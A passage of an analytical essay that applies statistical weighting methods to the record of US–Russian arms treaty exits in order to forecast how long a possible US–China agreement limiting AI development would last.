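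A cut-off date is easier to defend if the forecaster has a reason for it that doesn't depend on the exits. Woolf (2026) notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that agreements began to require significant cuts in deployed weapons only in the 1980s. Someone forecasting how long a demanding agreement will last might reasonably start when the INF Treaty came into force in June 1988. That gives 81 percent, almost the same as using all the cases.

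Another option is to drop old data only if they fail a test. In an example from *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), the average of a series shifts halfway through 500 observations. An estimate from all 500 is midway between the old and new averages, while one from the last 250 is close to the new average. The method switches to the shorter window only if the gap between the two estimates exceeds a threshold. The treaty record would not trigger such a switch at 2000 by any ordinary standard of significance. But a record with only four exits could hardly trigger one, so the lack of a switch is a weak reason to trust the old data.

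A forecaster can avoid picking a single starting date by averaging the forecasts from several. This method did well in the simulations when the break was small. For treaties, the average of the forecasts with starting dates of 1972, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 is 72 percent.

### Weights that halve every *h* years

A cut-off at the start of 2000 gives a case from December 1999 no weight and one from January 2000 full weight, which makes sense only if something changed abruptly. If conditions drift, it is more natural to reduce the weights gradually with age. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) studies economic models whose relationships change smoothly and finds a similar trade-off in choosing the window, the span of recent data used for estimation. As the window grows, one part of the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion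 to the square root of its length, while another part, caused by the drift, grows in proportion to its length. The paper proposes a way to choose the window in models that summarise many economic variables, which suggests that the choice is still far from settled.

With fading weights, something that happened *s* years ago counts as

2^(−*s*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for the weight to halve. The forecaster weights both exits and treaty-years this way. A treaty that was in force from *a* years ago until *b* years ago contributes

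(*h* / ln 2) × (2^(−*b*/*h*) − 2^(−*a*/*h*))

treaty-years. Take a half-life of ten years, counting back from 5 December 2026. Russia's exit from CFE three years ago counts as 0.81 of an exit, and the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002 counts as 0.18. The TTBT has been in force for 36 years, and they count as 13.

| Half-life | Weighted exits | Weighted treaty-years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
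|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 3.4 | 158 | 79% |
| 20 years | 2.9 | 115 | 75% |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 67 | 68% |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 31 | 58% |

A half-life of 20 years gives the same forecast as dropping everything before 2000, and a ten-year half-life gives the same forecast as dropping everything before 2010. Even a five-year half-life, which gives the 1990s almost no weight, gives a forecast well above the 43 percent from the 2020 cut-off. The main advantage of fading weights here is probably that the forecast depends less on whether an exit fell just inside or just outside the window.

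The forecaster still has to choose the half-life, *h*. A half-life of 20 years gives a case from 1986 about a quarter of the weight of a case from today, and some people may find that comparison easier to judge than the half-life itself.

### The power prior

Medical researchers often have an old trial that resembles a new one without quite matching it. For such cases, Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. In symbols,

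π(λ | *D*₀, *a*₀) ∝ *L*(λ | *D*₀)^*a*₀ × π₀(λ).

Here *D*₀ is the old data, *L* is the likelihood, π₀ is the prior held before seeing any data, and *a*₀ is the weight. The old data count in full when *a*₀ = 1 and are ignored when *a*₀ = 0.

For treaty exits, the formula simplifies. If the old period has *d*₀ exits in *T*₀ treaty-years and the new one has *d* in *T*, the forecaster uses *a*₀*d*₀ + *d* exits and *a*₀*T*₀ + *T* treaty-years in the survival formula. Giving the years before 2000 half weight yields four exits in 188 treaty-years and a 79 percent chance of lasting ten more years. A quarter weight gives 77 percent. Every possible weight gives a forecast from 75 to 82 percent.

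*The Power Prior*, by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, describes a version of the power prior that gives each older data set its own weight. If a forecaster treats each past year as a data set and reduces the weight by a constant proportion for each year further back, the power prior becomes the half-life rule.

The weight given to older cases can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a 183-patient trial of the drug AZT, using an earlier trial of 823 patients as the old data. The 95 percent interval for the drug's effect excluded zero only under the setting that gave the older trial the most weight. They advise against relying on a single setting, and the later review recommends including the two extremes, full weight and none. This advice is easy to follow for treaties before 2000, because the results at the two extremes differ by only 7 points.

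A forecaster can treat *a*₀ as another unknown and estimate it from the data. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant should not affect a Bayesian analysis, but when *a*₀ is uncertain, raising that constant to the power *a*₀ changes which weights look plausible. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) addresses this problem by rescaling the prior so that its total probability is 1 for every value of *a*₀.

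Even with that correction, the data provide very little information about the weight. If every value of *a*₀ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the average weight for the years before 2000 starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.47 once the treaty record is included. The survival forecast is 79 percent, the same as if the forecaster had set the weight at 0.50 without using the data.

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that more data of this kind would barely change the estimated weight if the two periods agreed. In their example, two trials of the same pair of drugs found risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, yet the estimated weight barely moved from its starting distribution. They prove that even with perfect agreement and unlimited patients, an average weight that starts at 0.5 can't rise above 0.6. The method therefore can't give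 old data full weight, though strong disagreement can drive their weight toward zero.

### Letting the eras inform each other

In a hierarchical model, each era has its own hazard, and these hazards are related. In the usual version, the logarithm of each era's hazard comes from a normal distribution with a shared mean and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the hazards are identical and the forecaster should pool the eras. If τ is very large, the forecaster can learn almost nothing about one era's hazard from another's.

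Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, prove that with two normally distributed data sets, the two approaches give the same answer when

*a*₀ = 1 / (2τ²*n*₀/σ₀² + 1),

where *n*₀ is the number of old observations and σ₀² is their variance. The formula gives *a*₀ a meaning, since choosing a weight amounts to saying how much eras tend to differ. It also gives each old observation less weight as the old data set grows, so a huge old record can't swamp a small new one.

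For other kinds of data the formula is an approximation that needs a large sample, and it fails for a period with no exits, because the log hazard then has no finite estimate. The model still works if one calculates the forecast directly. The next table shows the results for two eras divided at 2000, keeping the Gamma(0.5, 0) prior for the recent hazard. The first column gives a typical difference between eras (one standard deviation). The last column compares how well each assumption fits the record.

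| Typical difference between eras | Chance of lasting ten more years | Probability of the record, relative to no difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1.0 |
| Factor of 2 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Factor of 5 | 78% | 1.7 |
| Factor of 10 | 77% | 1.9 |

The record is slightly more likely if the eras differ a lot, but the last column could never exceed about 3, however large the differences allowed. A forecaster who started with 25 percent on each of the four rows would end with between 17 and 33 percent on each, and a forecast of 79 percent. Learning is slow in such models because, as Pawel and colleagues explain, the relevant sample size for estimating how much eras vary is the number of eras, and here there are two.

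Splitting the record into more periods provides more information for fitting the model. It also lets a forecaster use the alarming years since 2020 without relying on them alone. The earlier count has five periods: the years up to 1989, each of the next three decades, and the time since 2020. If their hazards follow a gamma distribution with a mean equal to the overall average of 1.8 percent a year and a standard deviation of the same size, the other periods contribute the equivalent of one exit in 56 treaty-years. The forecast for the current period then rises from 43 to about 71 percent.

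That estimate is arguably the most sensible single number so far, though it depends on how much the hazard is assumed to vary between periods. The counts in the five periods are about one and a half times as likely if the hazard was constant as if it varied as much as assumed here. A forecaster who acted on this weak evidence would pool the periods more heavily and get an estimate closer to 82 percent.

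### Which rule would have worked?

One way to choose among the rules is to test them on past periods. The table shows how many formal exits each rule would have predicted on 1 January 2000, 2010 and 2020 for the period that followed. Nobody in 2000 had a reason to treat that year as a break, so the rules that discount an earlier era use the end of the Soviet Union as the break instead. The predictions are averages, so they aren't whole numbers. They use the treaty-years that actually followed, which a forecaster at the time could only have guessed. The last column gives the probability that each rule assigned to all three outcomes, relative to the rule that weights all years equally.

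| Rule | 2000s | 2010s | 2020 to Dec 2026 | Relative probability of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Years before 1992 at half weight | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Only years since 1992 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Half-life of 20 years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Half-life of 10 years | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Only the last ten years | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
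| **Actual exits** | **1** | **1** | **2** | |

The ten-year window came closest, followed by the ten-year half-life. In general, the faster a rule discounted older cases, the more accurate it was. Almost every prediction was too low, and in 2020 every rule produced a probability below 10 percent for the two exits that followed. A hierarchical model with a break in 1992 would have produced predictions between those in the first and third rows.

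The backtest is much weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. In 2000 there were no past exits to learn from, so each rule's prediction for the next decade came from the prior's half exit divided by however many treaty-years that rule counted. For the 2010s, all six rules gave the actual outcome a probability between 26 and 27 percent. Nearly all of the ten-year window's advantage comes from the last period, and one of the two exits in that period was the American departure from Open Skies, by an administration that had already left the INF Treaty. Without that exit, the ten-year window's advantage over equal weights shrinks from 2.7 to 1.4.

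A forecaster who ignored the record and assumed a constant hazard of 2 percent a year would have beaten all six rules, with a relative probability of about 5. Two percent looks like a good guess only in hindsight, but the fact that a fixed guess beat every method of learning from the data is a sign that three periods and four exits are too few to distinguish good methods from lucky ones.

Today, the ten-year window contains three exits in about 43 treaty-years, which gives a treaty a 48 percent chance of lasting ten more years. Its success in the backtest should move a forecaster only slightly toward that figure. Someone who started with equal confidence in the six rules would now put 26 percent on the ten-year window and 10 percent on equal weights. Their average of the six forecasts for the next ten years, weighted by confidence, would fall from 72 to 69 percent.

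## How much weight should recent decades get in a forecast for AI agreements?

Recent decades deserve extra weight in a forecast of how long binding limits on AI would last, but that extra weight makes almost no difference to a forecast for existing AI arrangements. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. These arrangements resemble the 1963 hotline, and neither Washington nor Moscow has quit an agreement of that type in any decade. Limits on what each country may build would be more like the ABM and INF treaties, for which the weighting matters a good deal.

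### What exists to forecast

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when Biden left office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

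Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI) that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

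Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would share methods of testing AI models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

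Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go beyond the Lima statement, but no written statement from the talks includes it.

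The same summit gave reasons for doubt. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. The talks were warm but left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

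Russia may also become a party to an AI agreement. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The three presidents issued a declaration a week later, but none of its four points concerns AI.

Nothing on this list limits what any country may build. For examples of binding limits, a forecaster has to look to proposals, such as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligent AI until developers can make it safe. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any model with more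 than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training with more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date and borrows the "supreme interests" clause from the old arms treaties, but it makes leaving much harder. A government would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members could still respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because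 one country's exit could start a race. They concede that the terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Nonproliferation Treaty.

Terms like these would probably reduce formal withdrawals, but they might not make the limits last longer. The United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty in February 2019, six months before the American withdrawal took effect. A government that wanted to keep its chips could likewise accuse the other side of a breach and stop complying without giving notice of withdrawal. The commentary on the draft misses this because it dates Russia's abandonment of the INF Treaty to 2025, when Russia ended its later moratorium on the same missiles.

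Scher and colleagues also list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. These measures would work against a suspension as well as a withdrawal, but they would also give each government a new reason not to sign.

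### What have forecasters estimated?

In July 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would be parties to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 19 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 40 percent by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). These figures predate the 2026 dialogue, so they are probably somewhat out of date.

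They also concern whether a treaty will exist, which is a separate question from how long it would last. If a treaty has a 30 percent chance of existing by 2035 and then a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years, the chance of both is 15 percent. Raising the second estimate to 70 percent would increase the combined chance only to 21 percent.

In 2023 one forecaster used past agreements to estimate how long the United States and China would need to negotiate limits on AI training. The estimate was a weighted average of five classes of agreement. Bilateral nuclear arms treaties, which took 3.4 years on average, received only 10 percent of the weight. Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries averaged 9.4 years and received 20 percent. The other three classes were the first agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapons, multilateral agreements since 1945, and the subset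 of those multilateral agreements that dealt with security and were proposed by a great power. These classes averaged between 2.9 and 3.9 years. The result was 4.5 years, which the forecaster shortened to about four, expecting frightened governments to hurry.

The low weight on arms control hardly affected that estimate, because three of the other classes had similar averages. Durability varies much more between classes. The yearly chance that a country leaves a typical international organisation is probably below 0.1 percent, while the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lost a party at a rate of about 8 percent a year. A durability forecast that averaged five such classes would depend mostly on the weight given to each.

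### The case for favouring recent decades

An AI agreement signed in the next few years would have to survive under the same political conditions as the recent treaty exits. The president now negotiating with Xi has already taken the United States out of the INF and Open Skies treaties. Cold War cases come from a period when presidents of both parties stayed in such treaties.

Since 2000, governments have also made agreements easier to leave or given them end dates. The AI arrangements of 2026 are looser still, because a government can end a dialogue by not scheduling the next meeting, which is roughly how the Geneva talks ended.

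Rivals outside the agreement are probably the strongest reason to give recent decades more weight. The Soviet Union and the United States could limit their long-range missiles for decades without a third country catching up. In AI, outsiders are much closer behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would likely catch up in only a couple of years. On those figures, a two-party limit on AI could be threatened by an outside rival in its second year, whereas China's missiles became a problem for the INF Treaty in its third decade.

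### The case for keeping the Cold War

The recent record contains only five failures, counting suspensions as well as withdrawals. A forecast based on the last decade alone would largely reflect the choices of Trump and Putin.

Recent failures are also easy to overrate because they are vivid, while treaties that survive, such as the two nuclear testing treaties, attract little notice. In the summer of 1986, Reagan had just abandoned the SALT II limits, and the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was still standing. A forecaster who gave these events most of the weight would have expected little from arms control. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it stayed in force for 31 years.

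The parties would be different too. Russia made two of the five breaks, the suspensions of CFE and New START, and it may not be a party to an AI agreement. With every year weighted equally, five failures in 206 treaty-years give an agreement a 77 percent chance of lasting ten years. Leaving out Russia's suspensions and counting only the three American exits raises that chance to 85 percent, but this assumes that China would never leave, which nobody can know.

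The hotline, Incidents at Sea and launch notification agreements are the best available precedents for the incident channel. Together they have lasted about 157 treaty-years without an exit. The formula used for arms treaties gives an agreement like these a 97 percent chance of lasting ten more years. Changing the weight given to each decade barely affects that estimate, because none of these agreements has failed in any decade.

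But that figure is too high for a channel between Washington and Beijing. In August 2022 China suspended several military and other dialogues with the United States to protest the House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and high-level military contacts did not resume for more than a year. The Geneva talks lasted for one round. China may not keep such channels open through every crisis as the Soviet Union and Russia have, so a forecaster should put the incident channel's chance of working continuously for ten years well below 97 percent.

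On balance, these objections justify limiting the extra weight given to recent decades, but not removing it. The small number of events makes any estimate less reliable, including one that relies on the 30 quiet treaty-years before 1992. The presence of other rivals does distinguish the two periods, and it will probably persist.

### Would it be a treaty?

US presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. These executive agreements rest on an ordinary act of Congress or on the president's own powers, and they are as binding as treaties under international law. An AI accord may well take the weaker form, an executive agreement. Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, predicts that the US–China talks will produce a layered set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures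 over one to two years. It describes a single arms control treaty as unlikely.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last. It covers 7,966 agreements that the State Department listed as in force between 1982 and 2012, and it counts an agreement as ended when it drops off the list. Only 5 percent of all the agreements were treaties, and only 1 percent of the defence agreements were.

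Nyarko used a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature multiplies the hazard rate without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The model controlled for the agreement's subject, the president who signed it and the balance of power in Congress. The coefficient for treaty form was −1.17 when the president had strong support in the Senate and −1.32 when support was weak. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was therefore about 31 percent (exp(−1.17)) of the risk for a comparable executive agreement when support was strong, and about 27 percent (exp(−1.32)) when it was weak.

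For a typical agreement, the fitted curves give a 14 percent chance of ending by the close of the period if it is a treaty and a 40 percent chance if it is an executive agreement. (Nyarko also describes 0.15 and 0.5 as probabilities, but they appear to be cumulative hazards, since 1 − exp(−0.15) is 0.14 and 1 − exp(−0.5) is 0.39.) The gap remained in a harsh test in which Nyarko removed the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, in case presidents had made these entirely on their own authority.

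Nyarko's explanation is that winning two-thirds of the Senate takes considerable political effort, so a president who tries it signals a serious commitment. The slightly larger gap when the president had weak support fits this idea, though Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary. Another possible explanation is that presidents may send the Senate only the promises they already expect the country to keep. If so, a vote would not make a fragile AI accord more likely to last.

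Forecasters should not carry the whole effect over to AI. Nyarko's data include every kind of ending, even expiry on schedule, and executive agreements probably include many routine arrangements that nobody meant to last. The three hotline-type agreements took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and all have survived. But the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty, and the next president abandoned it. Nine of the ten arms agreements in the earlier count, all but SALT I, won Senate approval, so their record is that of the stronger form of agreement and needs some correction.

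### A worked forecast

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China sign an executive agreement that caps the computing power of any AI training run and requires each country to declare its large data centres and admit the other's inspectors. The agreement has no end date, and either government may leave on six months' notice. The forecast is the chance that neither government withdraws from the agreement or suspends its limits within ten years. Suspensions count as failures, as they did for New START.

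The table starts from the US–Russian arms treaties under two weightings and then makes two adjustments, each applied to the row above.

| Step | All years equally | Half-life of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Arms treaties, with suspensions as failures | 77% | 62% |
| Adjusted for an executive agreement | 63% | 42% |
| Adjusted for the first change of president | 56% | 38% |

The starting figures use the same survival formula as before. A ten-year half-life leaves about 2.5 weighted failures in 57 weighted treaty-years.

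The adjustment for legal form multiplies the hazard by 1.8, the square root of Nyarko's ratio of about 3.4. This applies half of the measured difference between treaties and executive agreements, on a logarithmic scale. If the hazard is constant, the survival chance is raised to the power 1.8, which lowers it from 0.77 to 0.63.

The accord would also face a new president in January 2029, because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term. All ten arms agreements in the count survived their first change of president, but the Iran deal and the Geneva AI talks did not. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva talks mainly to staffing, since diplomats and White House aides ran them without any agency that had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over those models. It finds that neither government has such an agency yet. One lapsed dialogue can't establish that cause,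 and a new administration's dislike of its predecessor's projects would explain the lapse equally well. Either cause would also put an accord made in 2027 at risk.

The last row therefore takes off a further tenth. A bigger cut would count the risk from a change of president twice, because such changes are probably one reason executive agreements end sooner, and the treaty record already includes some exits by new administrations.

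A forecaster who trusts the two weightings equally would estimate 47 percent. The earlier test on past decades favoured the ten-year half-life by 2.4 to 1, and a forecaster who fully trusted that ratio would estimate 43 percent. A little under even odds seems a fair central estimate for this accord.

Other choices affect the forecast as much as the weight given to recent decades. Removing the two nuclear testing treaties lowers the final figures to 44 and 20 percent. If the Senate approved the accord and a forecaster dropped both adjustments, the final figures would instead rise to 77 and 62 percent. Defensible forecasts thus run from about 20 to about 75 percent. In the table, the choice between the two weightings changes the forecast by 18 points, and the adjustment for form changes it by 14 to 20.

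The forecast doesn't correct for the speed of AI development, which is a reason to lean toward the lower half of the range. A cap on computing power could become ineffective within a few years if developers learn to get the same results with less. To address this, the draft by Scher and colleagues includes a review every three years and allows a technical body to revise the definitions. An accord without such procedures should get a lower estimate.

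### What should change the forecast?

Of the possible good news, Senate approval would raise the forecast most, by up to about 20 points, though by less if the accord passed easily because it required little. If the president who takes office in 2029 also approved the accord, the reduction in the last row would no longer apply, and a forecaster could then give the accord about a 52 percent chance of lasting ten more years.

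A halt to inspections or data exchanges should lower the forecast sharply if it continues for more than a few months. New START inspections stopped in 2020 for a reason unrelated to the treaty, and they never resumed. A formal accusation of cheating should lower the forecast less, since the ABM and INF treaties each lasted for years after one.

A third country or company approaching the frontier outside the accord would be a serious warning, particularly if the members had no plan to bring it in. Another would be Beijing suspending the AI dialogue along with other contacts during a crisis over Taiwan. If the dialogue continued through such a crisis, that would be the first good evidence that the two governments can keep AI separate from their other disputes.

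New developments in US–Russian arms control should affect the weighting. If Washington and Moscow replaced New START within a year or two, the failures since 2019 would look more temporary, and the forecast could move toward the 56 percent that comes from weighting all years equally. An exit from the nuclear testing treaties would move it further from that figure.

The incident channel will probably provide the first real test. Its survival past January 2029 would be only weak evidence that binding limits would last, since it requires so little of either side. But if a new administration let even the channel lapse, as happened after Geneva, a forecaster should give a more demanding accord considerably lower odds of lasting.
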